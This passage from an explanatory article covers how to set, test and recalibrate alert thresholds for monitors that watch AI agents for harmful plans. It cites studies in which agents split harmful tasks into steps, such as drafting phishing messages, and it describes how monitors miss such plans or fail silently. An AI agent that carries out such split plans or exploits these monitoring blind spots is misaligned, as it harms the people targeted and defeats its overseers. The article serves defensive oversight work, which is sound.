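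Earlier flags leave more time to respond. Ten of the monitor designs that Pramod and colleagues tested with Gemma 4 caught 78% to 96% of the split plans, but at most 6% to 50% had their first flag between the first harmful step and completion. Most of the others were flagged before the first harmful step. Of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, 18 were for preparation, such as drafting a phishing message. Blocking the agent at that point might be premature, but a reviewer could start watching it.

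While it waits, the organisation can take a step short of full action, such as holding a suspicious supplier payment for a day or asking a second manager to approve it. Some precautions need no alert. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) finds that, even with perfect detectors, occasional system resets can work better than responding midway through an intrusion. The best choice depends on how attacks develop and how well each response works.

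### Checking a threshold in use

If an organisation investigates only alerts, every plan it confirms will have crossed the threshold, so the monitor will appear to miss nothing. Swets and colleagues describe a similar bias in medicine, where doctors often confirm a diagnosis only in patients whose illness is advanced and easier to see. Reviewing some randomly chosen cases below the threshold reduces this bias.

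Reserving ten of the 200 weekly reviews for cases below the alert threshold would lower the share of dangerous cases found only slightly, from 53% to 52%. But ten reviews spread across all the cases below the threshold would almost never find a dangerous one. Choosing cases with scores between 3.09 and 3.54 works better, because that range contains 17% of dangerous cases and only about 800 harmless ones a week. The ten reviews would still find a missed dangerous case only about once in nine years.

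Random review is more useful for common harms. If 1% of cases involved minor fraud and the monitor missed half of those, ten random reviews a week would find two or three missed frauds a year. The organisation could then estimate the total number missed by giving more weight to the frauds that were less likely to be selected for review.

To test the monitor on rarer plans, the organisation can plant invented ones. If the monitor flags 53 of 100, its true sensitivity to such plans is probably between 43% and 63%. With 1,000 planted plans, the margin shrinks to about 3 percentage points either way. Software can remove the plans once the monitor has scored them, so this test need not take up reviewers' time. If the organisation keeps the scores, it can also see how many plans the monitor would catch at other thresholds.

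Reviewers' standards also need checking. In a US Air Force study from the 1970s, 121 technicians used ultrasound to look for cracks in the same 149 metal specimens. Swets and colleagues report that their false positive rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. An organisation can look for such differences by giving several reviewers the same cases, including harmless ones.

Thresholds also need recalibration when ordinary activity changes. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from WildChat. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from another public chat collection, even though the researchers had filtered both collections the same way. In the running example, an increase that large would raise the number of alerts from 200 a week to between 400 and 720.

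A weekly quota adjusts to such changes, but it can hide a broken detector, because reviewers would still receive 200 alerts if the scores became meaningless. Pramod and colleagues found that one model, on its default setting, used up its permitted output before it gave a score. The monitor did no better than chance, and the number of different scores it produced fell from 303 to 10. Counting different scores is therefore an easy way to notice some failures.

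### When costs and base rates are uncertain

An organisation that can only guess the base rate and how bad a miss would be can try a range of plausible values and see whether its decision changes. The next table shows how many false alerts the cost rule would allow each week with the bell-curve detector.

| Base rate | A miss costs 10,000 false alerts | A miss costs 100,000 | A miss costs 1 million |
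|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 1,000 | 7,300 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 7,300 | 36,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7,300 | 36,000 | 122,000 |

The numbers repeat along the diagonals because, when dangerous cases are rare, the rule depends almost entirely on the base rate multiplied by the cost ratio. In eight of the nine combinations, the organisation should review more than 200 cases a week, so it can decide to hire more reviewers before it knows the exact costs, although it cannot yet tell how many it will need.

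Whoever sets the threshold can also compare how much harm different wrong guesses would do. Suppose the true base rate is one in a million and a miss is as bad as 100,000 false alerts. At the best threshold, the expected weekly harm equals that of about 19,000 false alerts. This rises to 31,000 if the likelihood ratio cut-off is ten times too high, and to 39,000 if it is ten times too low. A cut-off a hundred times too low raises it to 122,000, more than the 100,000 expected with no monitoring. Scurich and colleagues show that such mistakes matter more for good detectors, because a poor detector provides less benefit even at its best threshold.

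The same approach can help an organisation choose between detectors. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared error of a detector's probabilities. Flores and colleagues show that it also averages the detector's expected loss over every probability threshold from 0% to 100%. In the running example, the plausible thresholds lie between about one in a million and one in 10,000, so more than 99.9% of that average comes from irrelevant thresholds. Flores and colleagues propose averaging over only the plausible range.

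An organisation can also plot each detector's net benefit across that range. Net benefit is the share of all cases that are true alerts, minus a penalty for false alerts that depends on the threshold. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) warns that the area under this curve has no meaningful interpretation, so the organisation should compare the curves themselves. If one detector is better throughout the range, the organisation can choose it without agreeing on exactly how harmful a miss is.
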